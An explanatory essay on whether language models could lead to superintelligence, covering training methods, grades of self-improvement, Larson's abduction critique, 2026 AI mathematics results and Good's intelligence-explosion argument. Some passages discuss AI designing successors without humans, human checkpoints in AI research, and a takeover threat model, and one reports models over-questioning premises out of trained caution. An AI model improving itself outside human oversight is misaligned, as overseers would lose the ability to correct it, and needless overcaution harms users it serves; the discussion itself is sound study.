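# Large language models as a path to superintelligence: the arguments for and against self-improvement

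## What does it mean to say that language models could lead to superintelligence?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both predicted superintelligence in the coming years. Both run companies whose main AI systems are LLMs. Critics reply that a text predictor is the wrong place to start. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms, including "language model", to mean different things.

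### How developers make and use a present-day model

Training starts with roughly all the public text on the internet, which developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage is called pretraining, and the average penalty on text outside the training set is the pretraining loss. Pretraining teaches the network much more than grammar, since it can't reliably predict the last line of a worked sum without doing the sum.

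Pretraining alone produces a base model, which is poorly suited to answering questions. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, demonstrates this with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with a remark about a president who resigned under fire, which no president of that period did. In ordinary text, such a fragment usually leads into more about the person and seldom into a name, so GPT-2 produced more about the person. GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, as the column notes, and a large modern base model would make up less. But when the prompt also asked for iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued the request as if it were part of a document instead of writing verse.

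Developers deal with that through instruction training, in which they continue training the model on examples of requests followed by suitable responses until it reliably responds to requests. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that are accurate and satisfy users, and teaches it to refuse some requests.

The most important training stage for the argument about superintelligence is a later one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers collect problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer, software that must pass its tests, or a proof in a formal language. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm makes the token sequences in the attempts that pass the check more probable. Nobody needs to have written a correct solution beforehand, which removes one obvious limit on a system that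 learns from human text. But the method works only where there is a verifier, meaning something that can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Supplying verifiers has become a business. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how Scale AI works with experts from various fields to build practice environments with realistic tasks and automatic grading, which AI companies use to train and test their models.

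This kind of training also changed how models answer. A model can write out its working before it gives an answer, trying an approach, checking a step or going back. On hard problems, attempts that contain such working pass the checker more often, so the training makes it common. A developer can then get better answers by letting the model write for longer, which uses more computation when someone asks a question, in addition to the computation used in training.

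An agent is the same model run in a loop. A surrounding program gives it a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command, until the work is finished or someone stops it. The columnist at The Argument was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, the agent found the newest screenshot on the desktop, read the error message in it and fixed the code, and the game then ran. Other agents do much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

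The claim that an LLM "only predicts the next word" is accurate as a description of how it produces output. One reader of the column in The Argument objected that every LLM at every stage is a next-token predictor, and that later training merely shifts the probabilities. A finished model does still produce one token at a time by sampling from a probability distribution, but later training changes what the probabilities represent. In a base model, they estimate how a human text would continue. After reinforcement learning, a token may have a high probability because sequences containing it were approved or passed a test, whether or not a human text would have continued that way. The claim therefore fits the first stage of training but does not accurately describe the finished system.

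The same reader also claimed that almost all the information in an LLM is already in the base model, whereas the columnist credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour to the work done after pretraining. Neither offers a measurement, and both could be right, since the knowledge might come from pretraining and the skill in using it from the later work.

### Superintelligence and general intelligence

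Scientific American defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. The breadth of this requirement makes it demanding. Go programs have beaten the best human players for years without being superintelligent. A model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime is not superintelligent either if it fails at other work that people do well.

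A sharper definition, from *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, is AI that strictly dominates top human experts in virtually every cognitive task that can be done by remote work, while running at least twice as fast and at a cost within a factor of five. Forecasters can test a system against this definition, but it is a minimum, since a system could meet it while being only slightly better than the best expert in each field. I. J. Good, the mathematician whose 1965 argument about an "intelligence explosion" lies behind most of this discussion, described a more capable machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

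Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary. Scientific American emphasizes flexible reasoning, the capacity to learn from one field and apply the lesson in another, and acknowledges that people keep changing the definition as machines master new skills. It adds that the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself. This seems right. Self-improvement could begin with a system that does AI research better than any person but falls short of AGI because it is bad at, say, teaching a child to read.

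### The direct route and the indirect route

On the direct route, language models themselves become superintelligent through more scale and more training. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, took a position close to this in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. McGrew thought the fundamentals that will shape the next decade and more were already in place: the transformer (the network design behind all current leading models), scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. McGrew expected reasoning to drive progress in 2025 while pretraining brought diminishing returns, so the claim was not that developers need only make the models bigger. The claim was also about AGI, and extending it to superintelligence requires the further assumption that the same methods do not stall somewhere around the human level.

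The indirect route requires less of language models. They only need to do research well enough to produce a superintelligent system, which might not be a language model itself. OpenAI's plan could lead to such a system. The company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This researcher would work under human supervision on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

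An objection to one route may not apply to the other. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* considers the possibility, which it rates unlikely, that more compute and data might not give LLMs the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress might then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. That would rule out the direct route but not the indirect one, because LLMs running many experiments might find the replacement or help people find it sooner.

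The objector can reply that if the missing ability is the one needed to find new ideas, the models cannot supply it themselves. Anthropic answers that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that its models already do this work well. This is a plausible description of recent AI research, but it does not settle what happens when further progress requires a new idea.

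### Four grades of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" is a looser term still, and people apply it to at least four different things.

The most modest form of self-improvement is a model revising its own answer. It drafts a poem or a program, critiques the draft, and writes a better version. The model's weights don't change, so the next user starts from the same model.

A model can also make lasting gains by producing training data for itself or a successor. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. It used no human games, but played against itself millions of times and came to defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players. This was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won each game. LLM developers similarly train models on exercises and solutions that models have written, keeping only the solutions that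 pass an automatic check. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a feedback loop in which better models help to write code and prepare training tasks, which can speed up the development of the next model.

At a higher level, AI helps human researchers build the next system. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. But people are still involved at the points where the process could go wrong. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. Over half of the successful agent tasks there in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

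The most radical form of self-improvement is AI that designs its successor without people. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then creates an even better one, and so on. Conitzer writes that this idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that the abilities of today's leading systems make it seem plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can run through many agents, automated evaluators and computing facilities, rather than a single program rewriting its own code, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

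As of late 2026, AI routinely revises answers, produces training data and assists researchers. AI that designs its successor without people does not yet exist. Anthropic, which reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for this, writes, "We are not there yet". The shift from helping researchers to replacing them is gradual, and *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a way to mark the stages. It splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. It is "autonomous" only at level 5, with little or no human involvement.

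Anthropic has since applied these levels to its own research and development. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%, but did none of it autonomously, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude models also did the rating, which makes the 26% figure less reliable. The absence of autonomous work is more believable because it fits OpenAI's account of its own researchers. Even a high score would not prove that AI can improve itself. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a highly autonomous workflow can still fail to improve its successor because its outputs fail evaluation or are never incorporated.

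People easily talk past each other because "recursive self-improvement" has so many meanings. Leading AI companies do not agree on a definition, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that a kind of self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, denied in October 2025 that self-improving AI had arrived, and spoke instead of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Thickstun and Clark hardly differ on the facts, but they apply the term differently. Usage is wider still in the research literature, where the works cited in *Auditing the Product, Not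 the Recursion* (2026) apply the term to systems for urban navigation, financial trading and recommendations. Researchers in China have proposed yet another scale, described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, which has five levels, with humans largely handling development at the lower ones. A company that announces progress towards self-improvement and a critic who calls it a fantasy may both be right, if the company means AI that assists researchers and the critic means AI that works without them.

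### Ceiling, completeness and speed

Once these meanings are separated, three questions remain, and an answer to one does not settle the others. The first question is whether the method has a ceiling, a level of ability that LLMs cannot pass however much their developers scale and train them. The computer scientist Erik Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), holds that systems which learn patterns cannot form new explanations. McGrew thinks the fundamentals are in place, and Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present methods can yield good research judgement. The second question is whether AI can carry out the complete loop, including choosing what to try and judging whether it worked. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and fears the result, told ABC News that the work is getting closer and closer to full autonomy. Thickstun, however,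 said that years of attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. The third question is whether progress would speed up or slow down if the loop did close. Good expected an explosion, and Aguirre expects acceleration because AI works so much faster than people. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks, with computing power as a further constraint. Some acceleration has already appeared. According to Salvaggio's summary, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year as much as they would earlier have risen in two, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

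## Can a system trained on patterns form new explanations, as Larson denies?

If Larson is right, language models have a ceiling at every size, and the indirect route suffers along with the direct one, because his objection concerns the kind of inference that learning from data can produce. The argument turns on abduction, which means inference from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

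1. General intelligence requires abduction.
2. Deduction and induction do not yield abduction, either alone or in combination.
3. Machine learning is induction from data. (The older, rule-based kind of AI was deduction.)
4. Therefore, progress on such systems is not progress towards general intelligence.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

A wet street can illustrate all three kinds of inference. If you know that rain makes streets wet and you hear rain on the roof, you can deduce without looking that the street is wet. In deduction, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Now suppose you don't know that rule, but on fifty rainy days you have looked out and seen a wet street. If you conclude that rain makes streets wet, you are using induction. You have generalised from cases, and a later case could contradict it.

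Suppose you know the rule and find the street wet. Inferring that it may have rained is abduction. As deduction it would be a fallacy, since a broken fire hydrant would also wet the street, so you have to keep checking. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a review of Larson's book with comments by Larson, gives a version in which the sun is out and the pavement is dry, which counts against rain. Then you notice a street-washing truck parked down the road, which becomes the better explanation.

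The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced abduction in the 19th century as a third kind of inference, alongside deduction and induction. Corfield's *deduction, induction, abduction* explains that Peirce presented the three as rearrangements of a single syllogism. For example, a syllogism may consist of a rule (all the beans in this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case, induction infers the rule from the case and the result, and abduction infers the case from the rule and the result.

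The scheme leaves out the hardest kind of abduction, in which the reasoner has to come up with the explanatory rule. With the beans and the wet street, the reasoner already has that rule. Copernicus, one of Larson's examples in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, didn't have one when he put the Sun at the centre of the planets' motions. At the time, the older model had plenty of data behind it and the new one had little predictive success. "Abduction" thus covers everything from picking a familiar cause to inventing a theory, and a machine might manage the first without the second.

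Larson thinks induction can't produce new explanations because it only extends past patterns. Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem in 1912 with a chicken that a farmer feeds every morning. Each feeding strengthens the chicken's expectation of the next, so the expectation is strongest on the morning the farmer wrings its neck. More feedings would not have helped the chicken, but a hypothesis about why the farmer was feeding it might have. Larson makes the same complaint about machine learning when he tells TechTalks that "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak".

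### What Larson does and does not claim

Larson accepts that AGI may be possible but rejects the idea that extending present methods will achieve it. The book's opening lines, quoted in Conversational Leadership's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, call the future of AI "a scientific unknown". The myth is the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the path to it. In an interview, Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson reasoned that since nature has developed general intelligence, people should eventually be able to do the same. But Larson told an audience in 2021 that without a fundamental innovation, the quest for AGI is "doomed to failure", according to Mind Matters (2021).

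Some of Larson's allies go further than he does. The information theorist William Dembski, who reviewed the book at length, argued for the claim in the title of his Mind Matters article, *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*. But a reviewer for the Independent Institute noticed that Larson never gives an argument for impossibility, and suggested changing "Can't" to "Don't" in the book's subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*.

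That reviewer also reduces the book to a simpler argument: human-level intelligence requires abduction, no one knows how to program abduction, and therefore computers lack human-level intelligence. This argument does not work against language models. No one knows how to write, rule by rule, a program that chats about any subject in good English, but training produced one. Larson therefore needs the stronger premise that no method can produce abduction from induction and deduction.

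### Does general intelligence need abduction?

Few people deny that humans reason abductively, but Larson uses the term "abduction" too broadly. The Independent Institute reviewer complains that it becomes a catch-all for human intelligence. The New Atlantis reports that Larson follows Peirce in extending it to ordinary perception, so that even recognizing an azalea counts as a guess from raw sense data.

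If abduction is defined this broadly, general intelligence certainly needs it, but it is then hard to argue that machines lack it, since image classifiers can recognise azaleas. *Probabilistic Abduction* makes the same point about machine learning in general. It argues that training a classifier is induction, because it goes from labelled examples to a function, while applying that function to a new picture is a form of abduction, because it works backwards from the features to a label.

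Larson could instead reserve the word "abduction" for leaps like Copernicus's. Machines might well lack abduction in that sense, but so do nearly all people nearly all of the time, and nobody concludes that those people lack general intelligence. The narrow sense matters more for superintelligence, since a system that greatly exceeds the best humans would have to match the best scientists. But it might reach the same theories by a different method. *In Erik Larson’s New Book, a Cogent Case*, a review in The Wire Science, objects that Larson assumes human intelligence is the only kind.

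### Can proposing and checking amount to abduction?

Larson argues that no mixture of deduction and induction can produce abduction, because the three types of inference are "formally distinct" and so two of them "can't be combined to get a third". This doesn't follow. Neither comparing two numbers nor swapping them is sorting, but a program that only compares and swaps can sort a list. Philosophers also disagree about how distinct the types are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special type of abduction. For example, someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the observations. If Harman is right, a system that does induction is already doing one kind of abduction.

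The usual way to build abduction out of simpler parts is to generate candidate explanations and then rank them. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for the ranking. The probability of a hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e* is proportional to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, times the probability of the hypothesis beforehand:

P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

In the wet street example, with invented numbers, rain falls on 30% of days and the washing truck comes on 5%. The chance of a wet road beside a dry pavement is 1% after rain and 90% after the truck. Multiplying each cause's frequency by this chance gives 0.003 for rain and 0.045 for the truck, so the truck is fifteen times as probable.

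Larson dismisses such methods as "abduction in name only", and he is partly right. The calculation can rank rain and the truck only because someone put both on the list. Dembski describes the difficulty well in Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021). He says that the range of possible hypotheses is virtually infinite, and that people somehow pick out the relevant ones, but nobody knows how to do this computationally. Researchers had long been aware of the problem. Legg (1995) reviewed a book by a laboratory at Ohio State University that wanted to make abduction a basic building block of machine reasoning, separate from classical logic and probability theory.

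Since Larson wrote, language models have become able to supply the list of candidate explanations. A model does not have to be very good at this if something else can reliably pick out the right answer. Suppose each attempt has an independent probability *p* of containing the correct explanation. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts give about a 99.3% chance of success. For a program that strings symbols together at random, *p* is so small that no feasible number of attempts would help. The model therefore needs some sense of what is relevant, which Larson and Dembski say nobody knows how to compute, but a weak sense may be enough.

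The verifier then has to find the few correct proposals among thousands of wrong ones. A proof checker can do that in seconds. For a hypothesis about a disease or a new material, the check may be an experiment that takes months, and for some historical questions there may be no decisive check. Proposing and checking can therefore produce explanations, as abduction does, but how well this works depends a great deal on the field.

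### Does training by induction limit a model to induction?

Pretraining is induction in Larson's sense, since it adjusts a network to fit many examples. But a process that forms no hypotheses can produce a system that does, as natural selection did when it produced brains. Larson accepts that nature developed general intelligence, so he can't easily reject this reply. Training keeps whatever internal procedure predicts the text well. To predict a detective story or a scientific paper, a model could work out the explanation, or it could recall what explanations of that sort usually look like. The training objective doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to work out the explanation.

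Larson's remark that the inferences must be in the data is less true of 2026 models than of 2021 models, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also strengthens lines of reasoning that no person wrote down, as long as they pass the check.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the most careful recent defence of the sceptical view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. They argue that a language model has a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". It samples likely words, and the result looks like abduction because the people who wrote its training text reason abductively. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then settle on the battery. A mechanic might give the same answer, but according to Floridi and colleagues, the mechanic infers it, whereas the model reproduces a familiar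 pattern, including the habit of ending with the most likely cause.

They separate weak abduction, producing a plausible explanation, from strong abduction, choosing the best one. They grant that models seem to manage weak abduction, and even strong abduction when someone supplies the candidate explanations. But in their view, a model does not check an explanation against the world. It also tends to explain too readily, often guessing when a person might say that more information is needed.

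This is a conceptual argument, illustrated with dialogues that Floridi and colleagues wrote themselves, and it concerns models that only complete text. They write that attaching other systems to let a model check its answers "only proves the point". That may be fair as a claim about the nature of language models, but it is less relevant to whether AI built on them could become superintelligent, because an agent that proposes an explanation, runs an experiment and reads the result does get feedback from the world. Randomness does not settle the question either, since Floridi and colleagues observe that whether a process counts as stochastic can depend on the level of description.

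However, their position leads to the prediction that a model that only matches templates should fail when a puzzle has a twist unlike anything in its training data.

### Larson's language questions and his later position

Larson's favourite evidence was language. Larson argues in the book that understanding language takes so much knowledge of the world that abduction is "central and irreplaceable" there. One kind of test he used is the Winograd schema. In the original example, councilmen refuse a permit to some demonstrators "because they feared violence", and a machine has to say who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators, though the grammar stays the same. Dembski's review, as Mind Matters quotes it, stated in 2021 that machines did no better than chance on such questions. In the Farsight interview, after the summer of 2022,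 Larson still thought that language models could not tell a person riding a horse from a horse riding a person. He added that a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him that an AI was intelligent.

In 2026 Larson conceded much of this. Larson writes in *After AI* that Anthropic had ingested the text of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, and that its model then "impressively went about answering the hard natural language questions" the book had posed as notorious challenges. (Larson is part of a class action against the company.) Larson describes the change in AI's abilities as a "quantum jump" and does not object, as a sceptic could, that the model had already been given the questions in the book's text.

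The concession weakens the original argument. If those questions require abduction, then a system trained by induction does abduction, or something that works as well. If they don't, then Larson overestimated how much of ordinary understanding depends on abduction, and the premise that general intelligence needs it loses its best support.

*After AI* makes a different complaint. The advance came from relaxing a constraint on how networks process text, together with enormous amounts of computing power and human writing. Larson is disappointed that "we didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves", including how people solve problems or where their intelligence comes from. He may well be right about cognitive science, but this is not evidence of a limit on what the models can do. People can build a machine that outdoes them without learning how their own minds work, much as aircraft engineers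 did not need to understand the muscles of birds.

Larson narrows the criticism further in another essay. *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models* argues that language models often reason quite well but misjudge what kind of reasoning a conversation calls for. A doctor who is told that a biopsy confirmed skin cancer moves on to treatment, while a model may go on asking whether there really was a diagnosis. Larson blames reinforcement learning that rewards caution. If that is the cause, different training could fix the problem, so this is a much weaker objection than the one in the book.

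Larson may take a harder line in his next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the investor Chee-We Ng. Penguin Random House's description of the book still says that most leading models rely on "statistical induction at scale", without any grasp of meaning or purpose, and calls this a conceptual as well as a technical limitation. Larson and Ng want AI that supports human judgement instead of autonomous superintelligent agents. Larson expects publication in January 2027, although Massive Bookshop lists the date as 11 May.

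### Experiments on abduction in language models

Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) tested the prediction about unfamiliar puzzles in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, using a method they call Elenchos. They start from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a notation in which every computation consists of defining functions and applying them. They then make a second version, in which some of the rules may or may not be different. The model has to work out from the behaviour of the two systems whether any rules have changed, and if so, which ones. Remembered explanations should be of little use, because people don't write about the altered system.

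Leading and mid-tier models often detected that a system had changed but had trouble identifying how. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some. More room to reason improved results modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The results fit neither side very well. Finding even one hidden rule change in an unfamiliar system is more than Larson's premises allow, but a scientist who regularly noticed anomalies and misidentified their causes would make little progress.

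*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026), a much broader study, shows more exactly where the weakness lies. It tested eight language models on 27 collections of problems, from everyday stories to medical diagnosis and failures in cloud computing, with 50 problems from each. Some collections have one version in which the model chooses among given explanations and another in which it writes its own. The average score fell from 84.5% for choosing to 38.2% for writing on a set of short everyday stories, and from 82.8% to 47.5% on a set of questions about causes.

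Proposing an explanation does seem harder than choosing one, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%. For the written answers, another model compared each explanation with a single reference explanation, so it could mark a sensible but different answer wrong.

The models did worst when the evidence arrived bit by bit. In one task they had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks, and received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Where models could choose what to ask or examine next, the share of relevant actions fell as the episode went on, for instance from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. On the cloud-computing failures, where models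 had to identify both the type of fault and the faulty component, the best model scored 10% and four scored zero.

The wet street example illustrates this part of abduction, since the person drops the first hypothesis after seeing the dry pavement. Failing to do so would be a serious weakness in a scientist. But Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum, and they ran each episode only once. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026. The study therefore can't establish how well the best systems revise their hypotheses when they can reason for longer.

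Other studies reach similar conclusions. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the GPT and Llama models it tested generally did worse on abductive problems than on deductive ones. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey by some of the researchers behind AbductionBench, concludes that abduction in language models "remains at an early stage".

Early-stage abilities can improve quickly, though. One of the AbductionBench collections consists of long detective puzzles, the sort of problem Larson illustrates with Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin. When researchers published the puzzles in 2023, they called them undoable for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a fast model and not Google's best, now solves 73.3% of the sample when it can choose among the suspects. Scores on such problems have risen as models grew, whereas they would be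 expected to stay near chance if pattern-learners were incapable of abduction. Models still have particular weaknesses in proposing and revising explanations.

### Are the mathematical results of 2026 new explanations?

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. As recently as February, Scientific American had reported that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems in mathematics. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, eventually staying below *n*^(1+ε) for every fixed ε greater than zero. The model found arrangements that exceed this bound. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls its proof the first historically significant one to come from an AI model. The proof was also innovative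 because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

In July, Anthropic's model Fable found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, which makes the map reversible near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it as a whole. Checking the counterexample takes little more than computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

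Two larger results came in November. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The second result was a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

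A skeptic could play down such results as search under a strict checker. Mathematics suits AI because programs such as Lean can verify each step of a proof and reject a wrong one. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University describes the commercial hope as combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics, which amounts to having one part propose answers and another check them. Larson could add that mathematics resembles Go. In the book, he says AI succeeds at games because they are "closed by rules", unlike a street in Manhattan.

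The description is accurate, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that the models were good at guessing what was relevant. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and a checker can't show which distant field might hold the useful idea, so checking alone would not have been enough. Nature reports a smaller case that shows this clearly. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another of Erdős's problems, number 1196, with a strategy that surprised specialists.

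How much the results count against Larson also depends on their type. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. A counterexample can show that a claim is false without giving much insight into why, so the Jacobian result is better evidence that AI can find counterexamples than that it can form explanations. A proof that VP ≠ VNP has to give a reason why every possible fast method fails, including methods no one has thought of, and exhibiting an object can't do that. Such a proof is much closer to an explanation. Schneier was writing before the November proofs, and whether they count as new applications of known techniques depends on how much of their method mathematicians come to regard as new.

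Another limit is that in all these cases people had posed the question, sometimes more than a century earlier. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge before the Riemann proof, said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Agents that do AI research are similarly weak at choosing which directions to pursue. A proof also settles a question, which evidence about the physical world seldom does. Copernicus had no comparable way to check his theory, and for decades the observations did not clearly favour it.

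Larson's premise that a pattern-learner cannot go beyond its data looks false for mathematics, since models have produced proofs that were not in their training text, though the ingredients may have been. These results are suggestive at best for empirical science, where someone has to decide which observations matter and it may take years to find out whether an explanation is right.

### A test with the knowledge of 1911

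*'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The theory could not be in the training data, because nobody had written it yet.

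By 1911 physicists had most of what they needed for general relativity. They had special relativity, and Einstein had argued that the effects of gravity and of acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that the orbit of Mercury turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. General relativity accounts for this figure, so a check on the theory was already available. Physicists still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and forming that idea is a very clear case of abduction in the demanding sense.

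A success would refute the claim that inferences must already be in the data, and would do so in physics rather than mathematics. The amount of help the model got would matter. If the experimenters asked for a theory in which matter curves space and time, they would have supplied most of the abduction themselves. A model that picked out Mercury's orbit as the anomaly worth explaining would have done more than one given it as an exercise. The experimenters would also have to keep out later knowledge, which can get in through modern editions, footnotes and misdated scans.

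A failure would be harder to interpret. The surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what present models train on, so the model might be too weak overall to be a fair test of abduction. Experimenters could partly control for this by giving the model problems whose solutions people knew in 1911. If it did well on those and still made no progress on gravity, Larson would have better evidence than any in the book.

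## Does Good's argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

Suppose Larson is wrong about explanations, and developers one day build a machine that reasons better than any person. The classic argument that this machine would lead to others far beyond it comes from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", he argued, the machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

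Good's earlier argument, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), requires only that the machine be "good enough" for people to set it to work designing a better one. This weaker condition suits the present debate better, because a system could be a superb AI researcher and mediocre at much else.

### The argument in steps

Good's reasoning can be spelled out as follows:

1. People build a machine, M1, that is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
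2. Designing intelligent machines is an intellectual activity, so M1 can design a more intelligent machine than any that people can design.
3. People designed M1. So M1 can design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than M1.
4. M2 is a better designer than M1, so it can design M3, and so on.

Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. The steps also don't specify how large each improvement is. If each machine were only very slightly better than the last, and by a smaller margin each time, all four steps would hold without anything resembling an explosion.

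The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful reconstruction of Good's argument. His three premises are that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. "Soon" means within decades. Chalmers counts a system as superintelligent only if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are wars, shortages, decisions not to proceed and anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other systems.

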